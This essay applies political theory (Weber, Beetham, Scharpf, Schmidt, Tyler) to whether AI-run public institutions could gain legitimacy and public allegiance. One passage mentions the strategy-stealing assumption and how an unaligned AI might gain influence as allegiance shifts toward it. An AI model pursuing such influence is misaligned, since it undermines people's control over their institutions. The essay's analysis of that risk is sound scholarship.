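# Legitimacy from democratic procedure, legitimacy from results, and authority earned by AI performance

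## Legitimacy, authority and public allegiance

Political legitimacy is the rightfulness of rule, as distinct from the mere power to rule. The word covers both a government's actual moral right to rule and the public's belief that it has one, and conflating the two causes much confusion. Rulers have based their claim to obedience on ancient custom, God, the vote and prosperity. Political scientists now sort many of these claims into input legitimacy, which comes from the governed having a say, and output legitimacy, which comes from decisions that serve them well. An AI system that ran a benefits office or a planning department better than officials do would have a strong claim to output legitimacy but hardly any to input legitimacy, and it is unclear how the public would view it.

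### Power, authority and a doctor's advice

Suppose a robber with a gun demands your wallet, the tax office demands part of your income, and your doctor, who has found that you are prone to seizures, tells you to hand over your car keys. You might well comply with all three.

*The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (Wolff, 1970) defines power as the ability to compel compliance by force or the threat of it. A robber has power in this sense. So does the tax office, but most people think it also has authority, the right to have its decisions followed because it made them. As evidence, Wolff points out that people talk about cheating the tax office but not about cheating a thief. Even people who hide income concede that the office had a right to the money when they call what they did cheating.

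The doctor is the harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which issues directives that give them reasons to act. A diagnosis carries theoretical authority. If you give up your car keys because the doctor has convinced you that you might kill someone, you are responding to the danger, as you would if a well-informed friend had pointed it out. On Wolff's account, this is no more obedience than accepting a good argument is. But Wolff also observes that patients often commit themselves to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, though only where their health is concerned.

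Within a limited field, a reputation for being right can produce something that looks a lot like obedience. An AI system with an excellent record is closer to the doctor than to the robber or the tax office. Much of the dispute about AI and legitimacy is over whether the deference people give a doctor could ever grow into the kind of authority a tax office has.

### The belief and the right

Social scientists usually study descriptive legitimacy, the belief among the governed that their rulers have a right to rule, while philosophers usually argue about normative legitimacy, an actual moral right to rule. A government can have either kind without the other.

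People often believe in a state's authority when it has no right to rule. Wolff argues that a functioning state proves only that its subjects believe in its authority, and they may be mistaken. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) makes the same point from social science. A government that is legitimate in the descriptive sense need not use its power for anyone's good, and governments have often used this legitimacy to win support for morally dubious laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby's point that oppressed minorities often see their country's institutions as illegitimate because they rightly perceive the social order as unjust. Even if a poll in such a country found a large majority content with its rulers, the minority would still have the better argument.

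In the reverse case, a government wins a clean election and obeys the law, but a third of the country, misled by false stories of fraud, refuses to accept it. Under most democratic theories, the government still has the right to rule, but part of the public no longer believes that it does.

For Thomas Hobbes, a sovereign that protects its subjects is fully legitimate, so effective rule and rightful rule are nearly the same. The contemporary philosopher Philip Pettit holds almost the opposite view, that a state is illegitimate if it imposes a social order in the wrong way, even if the order is just. If Pettit is right, an AI system could make excellent decisions for years without acquiring any right to make them.

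### Weber's three sources and Beetham's objection

The German sociologist Max Weber set the terms for the descriptive side. A state, in the definition that Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, made famous, is a community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Why do people obey it? Partly out of fear and hope of reward, Weber granted. But Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, argued that custom, personal advantage, affection and ideals do not make a reliable enough basis for rule even when a ruler has all of them. Rulers therefore also try to cultivate a belief in their legitimacy, and Weber distinguished three pure grounds for it:

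- **Tradition:** people obey a chief or king because they hold long-standing custom sacred.
- **Charisma:** they obey a prophet or war hero out of devotion to an exceptional person.
- **Legality:** they obey an official because they accept the rules and the right of whoever holds office under those rules to give orders.

Real regimes mix Weber's three types of legitimate authority, which are traditional, charismatic and legal-rational. Good results are not a separate type, but charismatic authority depends on them because it fades when a leader keeps failing to benefit the followers. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, who might have to do public penance or even abdicate after a drought or a flood.

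Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes Weber's rational ground differently from Weber himself, as the legitimacy of a government that solves real social problems. An AI-run office with a good record would fit into Weber's scheme on Engel's reading, but under Weber's own wording it would first need rules that gave it the office.

The British political theorist Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that if legitimacy were only people's belief in legitimacy, rulers could manufacture it, and the communist regimes of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because their public relations were poor. For Beetham, power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing that it is legitimate. His example is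 the British electoral system, whose results increasingly diverged from the votes cast, although society still thought elections should represent voters. On Beetham's account, the system's legitimacy was already weakening before the public said so.

Beetham sets three conditions for legitimacy, each of which power can meet to a greater or lesser degree. First, rulers must gain and use power according to established rules. Second, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled must justify those rules. This second condition requires that power come from a source the society accepts, go to people with suitable qualities, and serve a general interest. Third, the ruled, or at least the most important among them, must have expressed consent through a public act, such as voting or swearing an oath. An oath counts even if the person swore it for selfish reasons, because it creates a commitment.

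Good performance can provide only part of an AI system's legitimacy. A system that ran a hospital network superbly might satisfy people that it was competent and served the right interests, but it would still lack an accepted source of authority, and nobody would have consented to it. A legislature could supply the rules and a referendum could supply the consent, but then much of the system's legitimacy would come from those procedures rather than from its performance.

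Beetham also concluded that asking people whether they think their government is legitimate is the wrong way to study legitimacy. That seems too strong when the question is whether the public will shift its support, because researchers then need to measure what people think and do. But his warning is fair, since an institution can diverge from its society's values for years before a survey detects it.

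### Why rulers want willing obedience

A government can rule by force alone, but doing so is expensive. According to Levi and colleagues, a government without legitimacy has to pay for surveillance, rewards and punishment, while a legitimate one can rely on a good deal of voluntary cooperation.

According to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*, US taxpayers paid the Internal Revenue Service $5.3 trillion in that fiscal year, and enforcement accounted for $93.8 billion, or under 2%. The IRS spent $19.0 billion on all its operations, about 36 cents for every $100 it took in. No agency could collect $5.3 trillion through audits and seizures on that budget.

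Much of the tax payment that looks willing comes from people with little chance to evade, so not all of it reflects a sense of duty. The IRS finds that compliance is higher when a third party, such as an employer, reports the income, and higher still when the tax is withheld before the worker is paid. Levi and colleagues call taxpaying "quasi-voluntary" and add that people comply more readily when they expect the authorities to catch those who don't. One explanation for why Chile collects tax more successfully than Argentina is that its tax administration is better at deterring evaders.

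Levi and colleagues separated the felt obligation to obey from actual compliance, and attributed the obligation to two causes, fair procedure and the trustworthiness of government. They broke trustworthiness down into the motives of leaders, administrative competence and performance. Using 2005 interviews with 23,151 people in 18 African countries, they examined how willing people were to obey the police, the courts and the tax department. Trustworthiness and fair procedure were both associated with greater willingness to obey. A single round of interviews can't establish which came first, and saying one would obey is easier than obeying. But the model is useful here because it treats performance as one possible cause of legitimacy among several, whereas looser discussions treat the two as the same thing.

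In Beetham's account, a regime that relies on force has only one defence, which can collapse very quickly. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell once Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them. Long before that, they had been unable to ask their people for anything difficult. Wojciech Jaruzelski, then Poland's president, said in 1990 that the party had repeatedly tried economic reform and met public resistance every time, whereas a government with public confidence could demand sacrifices.

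Rulers can manage without legitimacy when they need little willing cooperation. Beetham gives the example of slave-owners who could easily buy replacements and cared little about the quality of the work. Similarly, many pre-modern states required almost nothing directly of most of their subjects. AI could allow more rulers to do without legitimacy. If machines made surveillance cheap and did the work of clerks and soldiers, force would cost less and rulers would have less need for public cooperation. The Shah of Iran's army became unreliable in 1979 in the face of repeated mass protest, but an automated force might stay reliable. The argument that rulers must seek legitimacy because coercion is costly may therefore apply less well to future states than it has to states so far.

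### Allegiance is more than use

Allegiance is the willingness to obey an institution, defend it and prefer it over its rivals. A shopkeeper may send parcels with a private courier every working day, trust it to deliver them and be satisfied because it usually has, yet owe it no allegiance. When a cheaper firm opens, she switches, and nobody calls her disloyal.

Use is the weakest of these signs, because people also use what they cannot avoid. Even a monopoly does not amount to authority in Weber's sense. A bank may be big enough to dictate terms to other banks, but it has authority over them only if they obey its orders because they are orders, whatever their content. Weber did allow that market power can gradually turn into authority, and gave the steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery as an example. Dependence on a courier or an AI service could develop in the same way, which would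 give its owner power over the people who depend on it but would not show that they felt any obligation to it.

People show allegiance to an authority when they support it at some sacrifice to themselves. A taxpayer shows it if she thinks the government wasted her money but still pays the next year because she believes she should. A survey in which people rate an AI system's decisions highly, or say they would use it again, therefore doesn't show whether they would stand by it after a year of poor results.

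### AI-run and human-governed institutions

In an AI-run institution, AI systems make the decisions and no person decides individual cases. An example is a benefits office where a model grants or refuses every claim and sends the decision letter. In a human-governed institution, people who answer to other people make the decisions, whatever tools they use. A benefits office is still human-governed if a caseworker reads the model's recommendation, makes up her own mind and answers to a minister. The arrangement inside that office, in which AI proposes and a person chooses, is hybrid decision-making.

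Engel notes that traffic lights long ago replaced policemen and that tax administrations use software to pick out suspicious returns for audit. People feel no loyalty to traffic lights, and if they accept their signals, it is presumably because they accept the authorities that installed the lights. The same could be true of an AI-run office under an elected government that can switch it off. Public support for the office might actually be support for the government, and a test of whether AI has earned allegiance would have to distinguish the two.

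The law can also be an obstacle to giving AI systems public power. According to Engel, German constitutional law requires that public power be exercised by officials who owe their posts to a chain of decisions leading back through parliament to the voters. Private bodies may sometimes exercise delegated powers, but only with an explicit justification, such as superior expertise. An AI system holds no office, so if it could exercise public power at all, it might need a similar exception, and superior expertise is the obvious justification.

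If an AI-run body gets better results than the human-governed body beside it, people may simply use it, as the shopkeeper uses her courier. Or they may transfer their allegiance to it, following its decisions even when this leaves them worse off and taking its side when the two bodies conflict. That would matter for the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea in AI safety that people can copy any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with theirs) uses to gain influence, and so gain influence in proportion to their own resources. Because allegiance isn't a resource on anyone's balance sheet, transferring it might shift influence over the future even if nobody's wealth changed.

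## Legitimacy from procedure, from results and from the process in between

A benefits office that gets nearly every claim right gives people good reason to be pleased with it, but not necessarily a duty to obey it. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this difference comes from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. In *Die Euro-Rettung als Demokratieproblem*, Scharpf (2013) recalled noticing, while teaching a first course on democratic theory at Konstanz, that the classic authors used two separate standards of legitimacy. He named them input and output after David Easton's systems theory, in which politics turns citizens' demands and support into government decisions. The distinction goes back to a German book of 1970, but writers on the European Union usually cite Scharpf (1999), *Governing in Europe*, for it.

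### By the people and for the people

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) holds that a legitimating argument must establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they conflict with what a person wants. He looks for such arguments in Abraham Lincoln's formula of government of the people, by the people and for the people.

The input argument for legitimacy is based on government by the people. Decisions should come from the authentic preferences of the people they bind, so that people obey laws they made themselves rather than an outsider's will.

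The output argument bases legitimacy on government for the people, which can solve some problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. Imagine a valley that floods every few years, where no farmer can afford a levee. No firm can sell protection to one house without protecting the neighbours for free, and a voluntary fund fails because everyone waits for others to pay. A government that can tax the whole valley can build the levee, so people who obey it gain some control over a fate they share.

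The more sacrifice a government demands, the more legitimacy it needs. Scharpf (2012) observed in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity and Its Collapse* that nobody needs a legitimating argument to comply with a policy they already like. A body with a weak claim to obedience can therefore go for years without trouble, until it has to impose a serious loss on someone.

### Why majorities need a shared identity

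Lincoln spoke of "the people" as a single group, but the people in the valley disagree with each other about the levee. Families on the hill don't want to pay for it because their homes never flood.

One answer is to act only by consensus, since under a Roman-law maxim someone who has consented to a thing can't claim damages for it. But the families on the hill can then block the levee, and the valley floods again. Majority rule gets the levee built, but then the outvoted need a reason to obey. The usual reason given is that they had an equal chance to take part. Scharpf compares this argument to a duel, in which the loser of a fair fight has no right to complain. He thinks it may persuade a defeated candidate for office, but finds it harder to see why it should persuade an ordinary citizen.

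He argues that majority rule can bind the losers only if the majority counts the minority's welfare among its own concerns. Hostile majorities don't do this (his examples are Nazi Germany and Bosnia), and neither do majorities that look after only themselves. People will let strangers hold that much power over them only if they see those strangers as members of the same group, with a common fate.

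Scharpf borrows a thought experiment from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, in which Germany annexes Denmark and gives the Danes full representation in the Bundestag, the German parliament. The Danes would still be outraged, because they would think that Danes, not Germans, should rule Danes. Being a permanent minority would not fully explain their outrage, since the German Greens might be one too. The output argument also needs a shared identity, because a government that asks for sacrifices in the common interest has to be clear about whose interest it means.

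The weak point is that Scharpf can't say what makes an identity strong enough. Language, religion, history and institutions all matter, but Belgium and Canada have struggled with the kind of divisions that Switzerland manages well. In practice, the best sign of a strong enough identity is that minorities put up with losing, which is what he uses identity to explain.

### The two halves of output legitimacy

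Output legitimacy, as Scharpf defines it, requires more than good results. A government must solve collective problems effectively, which is the positive half of the definition. The negative half limits what the government may do, so that a majority can't abuse its power over minorities or individuals, and office holders can't use theirs for themselves and their clients. The protections he lists are constitutional rights, independent courts, checks and balances, public debate and accountability to voters.

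Suppose a government ends a crime wave by locking up every young man in the worst districts without trial, and most residents are grateful. The government has met the positive half of Scharpf's standard but failed the negative half, so in his terms it is not governing for the people. Political scientists use the term "performance legitimacy" when rulers rest their whole claim on growth or order. That is a weaker claim than output legitimacy in Scharpf's sense.

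The two halves also conflict, because a court or second chamber that can stop an abuse can also stop a good policy. Britain concentrates power in the government of the day. When Scharpf was writing, Germany had coalition governments, an opposition veto in the federal chamber, an activist constitutional court and an independent central bank. He attributed such differences to history and saw no reason to expect countries to converge.

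Elections support both input and output legitimacy. They let people govern themselves, and they protect the quality of results because voters can remove a failing government long before anyone starts a revolution. Scharpf calls this the most important safeguard of output legitimacy. He had earlier explained how it might work even if most voters are selfish. A single vote has so little effect on a voter's own income that she loses little by casting it for the public good. If some people do so, and they might swing the election, politicians have a strong reason to choose policies they can defend as serving everyone. This theory is hopeful, but Scharpf also worried about elections decided by the stock market or even an earthquake, whether or not the government was responsible.

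Some colleagues accused Scharpf of falsifying the democratic principle by treating output as the equal of input. In 2013 he went further and ranked output first. He argued that coercion is justifiable only if it serves the general interest and justice among the governed, and that democratic self-government is a later addition that depends on many preconditions. This ranking supports government by AI less than it seems to, because the standard he puts first includes justice and he relies mainly on elections to enforce it. If an AI-run body achieved superb results without elections, it is unclear who would dismiss it once the results got worse.

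### Deliberation as a bridge

Few modern theorists believe that a majority is right simply because it is a majority. Many who emphasise input want laws to come out of public reasoning, an ideal known as deliberative democracy. Scharpf thinks this ideal connects his two kinds of argument, because it specifies an input procedure that should favour good outputs. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that people can presume the conclusions of the right kind of debate to be reasonable, even though those conclusions may be wrong.

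Scharpf thinks Habermas's conditions are so strict that only a small elite of philosopher-kings could meet them. Real debates take place among politicians, lobbyists, experts and journalists, and the media distort them. But he believes these debates can still achieve much of what Habermas wants if they are public and open to contradiction. Publicity forces people to defend selfish demands with claims that others can test. A lobbyist for sugar growers can't go on television and say that a subsidy will make her clients rich. She has to say that it will save rural jobs, and an economist can then point out that it won't.

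He also expects debate to change what voters want. His examples are small countries with open economies, such as Denmark and the Netherlands, whose citizens have long known that their governments can't control everything. He suggests this realism helps explain why they seem to trust politics more than citizens of larger countries do. The comparison is loose, since small rich countries differ from large ones in many other ways.

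### Throughput legitimacy

Easton said little about what happens between input and output. To fill that gap, Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, proposed a third kind of legitimacy, throughput, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010). Throughput legitimacy depends on the quality of the governing process. Schmidt also added government *with* the people to Lincoln's "of the people, by the people, for the people", to cover the consultation of organised interests.

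Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, judges a process by five criteria. Efficacy means that officials work efficiently and competently. Accountability means that they explain their actions to a body that can judge and perhaps punish them. Transparency gives the public access to information about decisions and how officials reached them. Openness is a willingness to deal with any group that wants a say, and inclusiveness is the effort to bring those groups in without favouring some over others. Efficacy is separate from good results, since even a well-run office can administer a policy that fails.

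Improving a process in one respect can damage it in another. EU institutions sped up lawmaking by striking early deals in small meetings, but this cut short parliamentary debate and shut out smaller parties. The share of such deals rose from 28% in 1999–2004 to 80% in 2004–2009. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has put so many documents online that ordinary readers may find it harder to learn what matters.

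Schmidt's main claim is that good results can make up for citizens having little say, and that a strong say can legitimate a policy that doesn't work very well. Good process can't make up for a lack of either, but bad process can damage both. For example, the Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal hurt trust in the Commission's procedures, obscured achievements such as its work on enlarging the EU, and helped Eurosceptics argue that the EU was undemocratic.

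The Santer case illustrates the damage well, but a few cases can't establish that good process never compensates for anything. Levi and colleagues found a link between fair procedure and willingness to obey, which suggests that good process adds some legitimacy of its own. Schmidt could accept that, since she claims only that process can't substitute for input or output. In 2010 she was somewhat more hopeful and thought that input, output and throughput could strengthen one another, though she already doubted that better rules alone would do more than avoid putting citizens off.

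Schmidt and Scharpf classify accountability differently. Scharpf includes it in the negative half of output. Schmidt counts officials' duty to answer to experts or parliaments as throughput, and separates it from voters' power to punish politicians. Both would reach much the same verdict on a secretive agency with excellent results. It would fail Scharpf's output test outright, while for Schmidt it would pass on output but fail on throughput, and that failure would cast doubt on the results.

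They differ more over whether good results can replace a say in decisions. Scharpf believes elections are the main safeguard of good results. If he is right, a body that gives up input for output also gives up its best protection against bad output. The European Union has come closer than any democracy to trading input for output.

### Why the European Union leaned on results

The EU had little besides results on which to base its legitimacy. Its citizens can't vote out a European government, and only 43% of them voted in the 2009 European Parliament election. Europe also lacks the common identity that would make Danes accept defeat by a continental majority. The EU could offer peace between old enemies and growing prosperity, which, as Scharpf notes, its supporters considered beyond political dispute. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, read Scharpf's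 1999 book as concluding that the EU's democratic legitimacy rests on policy outputs rather than proper procedure. They add that he defended some delegation to unelected bodies as normal, since every advanced democracy leaves matters such as constitutional rulings and criminal prosecution to people voters don't choose.

Even so, the claim to legitimacy from results was incomplete. Scharpf (1999) argued that economic and legal integration was weakening national governments' ability to solve problems, and that Europe had not yet developed an effective and legitimate replacement.

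Cooperation also had a drawback, which Scharpf showed with a simple model. Countries A, B and C share a problem that none can solve alone. The possible outcomes lie on a line, where 0 means no agreement, and the voters of A, B and C want outcomes 1, 3 and 5. A country's loss is the distance between the outcome and what its voters want, plus any payment it makes and minus any it receives.

| Outcome | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Total loss |
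|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement (0) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| A's choice (1) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B's choice (3) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C's choice (5) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B's choice, with B and C each paying A one unit | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

B's choice has the lowest total loss, but A would veto it because A does better with no agreement. If B and C each pay A one unit, A does as well as it would under its own choice, and B and C each do one unit better than under A's choice. This is the best output the three could hope for. On the input side, however, the voters in A and C don't get the policy they wanted, and the voters in B get it but have to pay. The negotiators could reach the bargain only by trusting one another in private, so their governments can't fully explain it at home. Their parliaments can only accept or reject it.

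Before the euro crisis, few Europeans protested against this. Scharpf's explanation is what he calls legitimacy intermediation. Citizens rarely dealt with the EU directly, because national tax offices, agencies and courts applied European rules, and voters who disliked those rules could punish their own government. The EU was a government of governments and relied on its members' legitimacy. Its members also tended to block any policy that would have enraged their voters, so the EU seldom needed much legitimacy.

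This arrangement did not cover the European Court of Justice or the European Central Bank (ECB), over which national governments had no direct control. National courts and central banks are also independent, but they operate in what Schmidt calls the shadow of politics. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, could threaten to pack the US Supreme Court when it kept striking down his programme. Correcting a European court ruling based on the treaties requires a treaty change that every member state must ratify.

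Schmidt also doubts that the value of results is self-evident. To protect free movement, the European court restricted national unions' right to strike in the Laval and Viking cases. Someone who values an open market can call that good performance, while a Swedish trade unionist may think it destroyed something more valuable. Carrying out a policy perfectly won't satisfy people who reject its purpose.

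### How the euro crisis broke the claim

The ECB's authority over the euro rested on a belief that experts free from electoral pressure would serve the common good better than politicians could. Scharpf argues that this belief depended on what he calls the monetarist fallacy. According to monetarist economics, a country can have growth without inflation if an independent central bank keeps prices stable and the government avoids large deficits. Europe's leaders assumed that the same policies would work for very different economies sharing a single interest rate, although several economists had warned that they wouldn't.

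The single interest rate was too high for Germany, which went through a long recession between 2001 and 2005. It was too low for Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, where cheap credit fed a boom in borrowing and property. When international lending collapsed in 2008, those countries were hit hardest, and their governments' debts rose sharply. Creditor governments blamed reckless public spending. Scharpf accepts that explanation in part for Greece, but points out that Ireland and Spain had brought their public debt far below the EU's limit before the crisis.

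By his account, the ECB had done exactly what its mandate required, and every member state had ratified that mandate. Correct procedure did nothing to save the claim to legitimacy based on results, much as Schmidt's theory would predict.

The rescue destroyed the borrowed legitimacy as well. The EU and the International Monetary Fund lent money to the debtor states on condition that they cut budgets, laid off public employees and loosened their labour laws. Greece could not hold a referendum on the terms. In Portugal, in May 2011, every party with a chance of governing had to promise to carry out the programme whatever the result of the coming election. Citizens could now see who was making the decisions, and the Portuguese could not vote for or against Angela Merkel. Scharpf argues that German voters could authorise their government to accept common rules for all member states, but not to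 impose special sacrifices on the Portuguese. By 2013, according to Scharpf, unemployment had passed 25% in Greece and Spain, and youth unemployment had passed 50%.

New rules in 2011 widened the problem by allowing the Commission to investigate countries for economic imbalances such as rising house prices or private debt, many of which governments don't directly control. The Commission can then recommend almost any national policy it thinks useful, and enforce the recommendation with penalties unless a large majority of governments votes to stop it. Scharpf objects that a body with so much discretion needs either narrow limits or democratic accountability, and the Commission had neither. Their absence would be a failure of the negative half of output legitimacy even if the Commission's economists were always right.

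The process lost legitimacy too. EU officials realised that the budget rules were making things worse and began to apply them more flexibly, but publicly denied it. Schmidt thinks the flexibility improved the results. But the denial made officials look incompetent or dogmatic for defending rules that didn't work, and it let populists claim that only they were telling the truth. Perceptions improved after the Commission under Jean-Claude Juncker admitted to the flexibility and published rules for it.

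Scharpf's economic diagnosis is open to dispute, but his argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on all of it. Whoever caused the crisis, millions of people were suffering under decisions they had no means of changing. Good results had previously made up for their lack of a say. Once the good results stopped, the EU had little support left, because it had never built up much of what Easton called diffuse support, the kind that survives bad results.

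### Three AI-run bodies in the scheme

The first example is an imaginary housing benefits office in which an AI system decides every claim. Parliament created the office by law, each decision comes with reasons, and claimants can appeal to a judge. The minister answers for the office in parliament and can switch the system off. If the office is fast and accurate, it does well on both halves of output legitimacy and on throughput. It has no input legitimacy of its own but borrows some from parliament, as the EU borrowed from its members. It can do so only while the minister can change how the office works in practice. If nobody in the ministry understood the system, or the government could no longer pay benefits without it, a claimant could vote the minister out and still face the same decisions. Portuguese voters were in roughly that position in 2011.

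A private company's AI system that allocates treatment across a region's hospitals would be in a weaker position than the ECB, which at least had a mandate that elected governments had agreed to. Suppose more of the system's patients survive than patients in public hospitals do, but the company publishes no criteria and hears no appeals. The system then has only the positive half of output legitimacy. Hardly anyone will mind while there are enough beds. But when there is a shortage, the system may refuse a transplant to a patient who will die without it. The company can tell her family that its methods save more lives overall, and this may well be true. But it can't show them that the system doesn't favour the company's best customers, and they have no way to remove the system.

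The last body learns far more about residents' wishes than any election could, but it lacks much of what input legitimacy requires. A city's AI system interviews every adult resident in private for an hour each year, works out what they want and adopts the budget that comes closest to satisfying them all. A resident who wants a neighbouring district's clinic closed to pay for a swimming pool never has to defend the idea in public, and the people who use the clinic never get to answer her. If enough residents want the pool, the system will record the minority's wishes perfectly and then override them. More accurate measurement can't make the majority care about the minority or give the minority rights. Residents also can't check that the system has understood them, or dismiss it if the budget turns out badly. The city could supply much of what is missing by publishing the system's budget as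 a draft, letting people argue over it and putting it to a vote, but people would then be making the decision, and the body would no longer be AI-run.

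## Whether people value a say for itself or for what it gets them

A parent may want a vote on the school budget because she believes she has a right to one, or because the school roof leaks and she wants it fixed. If she only cares about the roof, she won't miss the vote once somebody reliably mends the roof without asking her. Similarly, if people want a say in government mainly to get good results, they could accept a body that delivers better results without giving them a say. If they value the say for itself, the results would have to be good enough to make up for losing it, and perhaps no results would be. Researchers have tested this on human institutions by methods that include charging people for influence over a tax and estimating how much money would persuade them to give up elections.

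### Paying for influence over a tax

Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023), in *Outcomes or participation?*, ran an experiment with 98 people, most of them students, at the University of Trento in Italy. Each participant earned 100 tokens, worth about €6, by moving ten sliders on a screen to the right positions. Participants then owed 30 tokens in tax, but they could pay anything from 0 to 30. They knew there would be no audit or penalty, so anyone who cared only about money would have paid nothing.

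The tax went to public bodies. The list of ten included the Italian Red Cross, the local hospital, the army and the local tax authority, and the researchers deliberately chose some that students were unlikely to favour. Participants marked the bodies they were comfortable funding and guessed which three would be most popular.

By default, a random draw picked the recipient. Participants could pay to move to one of three regimes in which their preferences counted. Each participant named the most she would pay, and the researchers drew a price at random. If her offer was above that price, she moved and paid only the drawn price, so she had no reason to overstate or understate her limit. Each participant also stated how much tax she would pay under each of the four regimes.

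| Regime | Who received the tax | Average offer to leave the draw (tokens) | Average tax paid (out of 30) | Share paying in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | One body picked by lot | – | 4.3 | 3% |
| Winner takes all | The most widely accepted body | 4.3 | 8.2 | 5% |
| Top three | Half, a third and a sixth to the three most accepted | 4.7 | 10.9 | 7% |
| Proportional | Every body, in proportion to its support | 4.9 | 11.5 | 14% |

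Participants were willing to pay for influence, and they paid two to three times as much tax when they had it. They also paid about one token more for each additional body they were comfortable funding. More influence raised payments by about the same amount whether people were comfortable funding few of the bodies or many.

Participants' guesses about which bodies were popular weaken the case that they valued a say for itself. Most expected the Red Cross and the hospital to be the most popular, and nearly everyone was happy to fund them. Those who expected the vote to go their way offered the most for a say. Someone who accepted all three of the bodies she expected to be most popular would offer an estimated 5.2 tokens or so. Someone who accepted none of them would offer an estimated 1.1, which the sample is too small to distinguish from zero.

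Engel and colleagues concluded that people mostly wanted a say to get outcomes they liked, although the say itself also had a small separate effect on the tax they paid. In a 2026 summary of the experiment, Engel calls the say a "technology" for getting results and doesn't mention the separate effect.

The evidence for that separate effect is weak. The researchers inferred it because the differences between regimes stayed exactly the same when they controlled for how many of the expected favourites a person accepted. But each participant stated a tax for all four regimes. Her view of the favourites was the same in every one, so it can't explain why she stated a higher tax under one regime than another. Controlling for it would have left the differences unchanged even if participants had cared only about where the money went.

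The design also changed both whether people had a vote and where the money was likely to go. Someone who was comfortable with only the Red Cross and the hospital had a one-in-five chance of funding either under the draw, and a near certainty under winner takes all. She might pay more tax under the vote just because the money was going somewhere better. A cleaner test would impose the recipient people like best and see whether a vote still made a difference. The researchers came close to this in a pilot study that made the Red Cross the default recipient. They report that its popularity masked the effects of the different regimes, as one would expect if people care little about voting once they have a good outcome.

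Even a perfect version of this experiment would leave out much of what a vote is for. Participants decided once, over a few euros, and nobody could go on to abuse the power to choose the recipient. A real vote also gives people some protection against rulers who might turn bad later. That protection is still a means to an end, but a record of good results alone can't replace it.

Other experiments had similar results. In one by Arnesen (2017), which Engel and colleagues describe, a sum of money would go either to a participant chosen by raffle or to a charity. Some participants were told that they had a say. All participants then learned of a randomly chosen outcome and rated how acceptable the decision was. Only their preferences about the outcome explained the ratings. Esaiasson and colleagues (2012) gave school classes a similar choice between spending money on themselves and donating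 it, and pupils rated direct participation by everyone as the fairest method. People may well think one procedure is fairer than another without caring enough about the procedure to accept a result they dislike.

*Voice and Punishment*, a World Bank working paper, found in an online experiment across 50 countries that letting people tell the government how to spend money improved their attitude to paying tax. That could mean they valued being heard, or that they expected the government to listen and spend the money better.

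### Fair treatment by the police

The American psychologist Tom Tyler, who co-wrote the African study with Levi and colleagues, has long argued that people judge authorities mainly by procedural justice, meaning whether an authority makes its decisions fairly and treats people decently. If he is right, excellent results would not be enough even for people who care little about voting.

Sunshine and Tyler (2003), in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, tested this with a survey about the New York police. In 2001 they posted a questionnaire to a random sample of the city's registered voters, and 586 (22%) replied. It asked how fair the police's procedures were, how well the police fought crime, how evenly they distributed services and how likely lawbreakers were to get caught. Sunshine and Tyler then calculated how strongly each judgement was associated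 with seeing the police as legitimate, holding the others constant.

When two people differed by one standard deviation in how fair they thought police procedures were, their views of police legitimacy typically differed by 0.62 standard deviations (a standardised coefficient of 0.62). The coefficient was 0.20 for performance and 0.11 for the fair sharing of services, and the risk of getting caught made no difference. Legitimacy predicted whether people would help the police (0.30) much better than performance did (0.11).

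The researchers ran a harder test after the attack on the World Trade Center, because earlier research suggested that people care more about effectiveness and less about process in dangerous times. In the summer of 2002 they interviewed 1,653 New Yorkers by telephone. Fair procedure still came first at 0.35, followed by the fair sharing of services at 0.21. Performance, this time measured by neighbourhood conditions, came to only 0.07.

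These surveys can't establish that fair treatment causes legitimacy. Sunshine and Tyler acknowledge that legitimacy might instead influence judgements of fairness, and say that only experiments could settle the question. Someone who already likes the police will probably call them both fair and legitimate. In the first survey, the judgements and the respondents' backgrounds together explained 73% of the variation in legitimacy, so high a figure that some questions may have measured the same attitude twice. The same approach explained only 9% of the variation in whether people said they obeyed the law.

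Fair treatment is also different from a say in government. A driver may feel that an officer heard her out and applied the rules evenly, even though she had no part in choosing the officer or writing the rules. In the terms of the previous section, this is throughput rather than input. Tyler's results therefore count against an institution that relies on performance alone, but not necessarily against an unelected one. An AI-run office could apply its rules evenly and explain its decisions. Experiments with AI deciders can test whether people would experience that as fair.

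### Rothstein's case against relying on elections

If fair treatment matters this much, elections may contribute less to legitimacy than most democrats assume. In *Creating Political Legitimacy*, Rothstein (2008) argues that governments gain and lose legitimacy on the output side, through the quality of their administration. His standard of quality is impartiality, which means that officials applying a law or policy should consider only the facts about a person that it tells them to consider.

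He starts from what is at stake for an individual. One vote almost never decides an election, and many people don't bother to vote. But if the fire brigade won't come to your house because of your ethnic group, or the hospital ignores you, you are in serious trouble.

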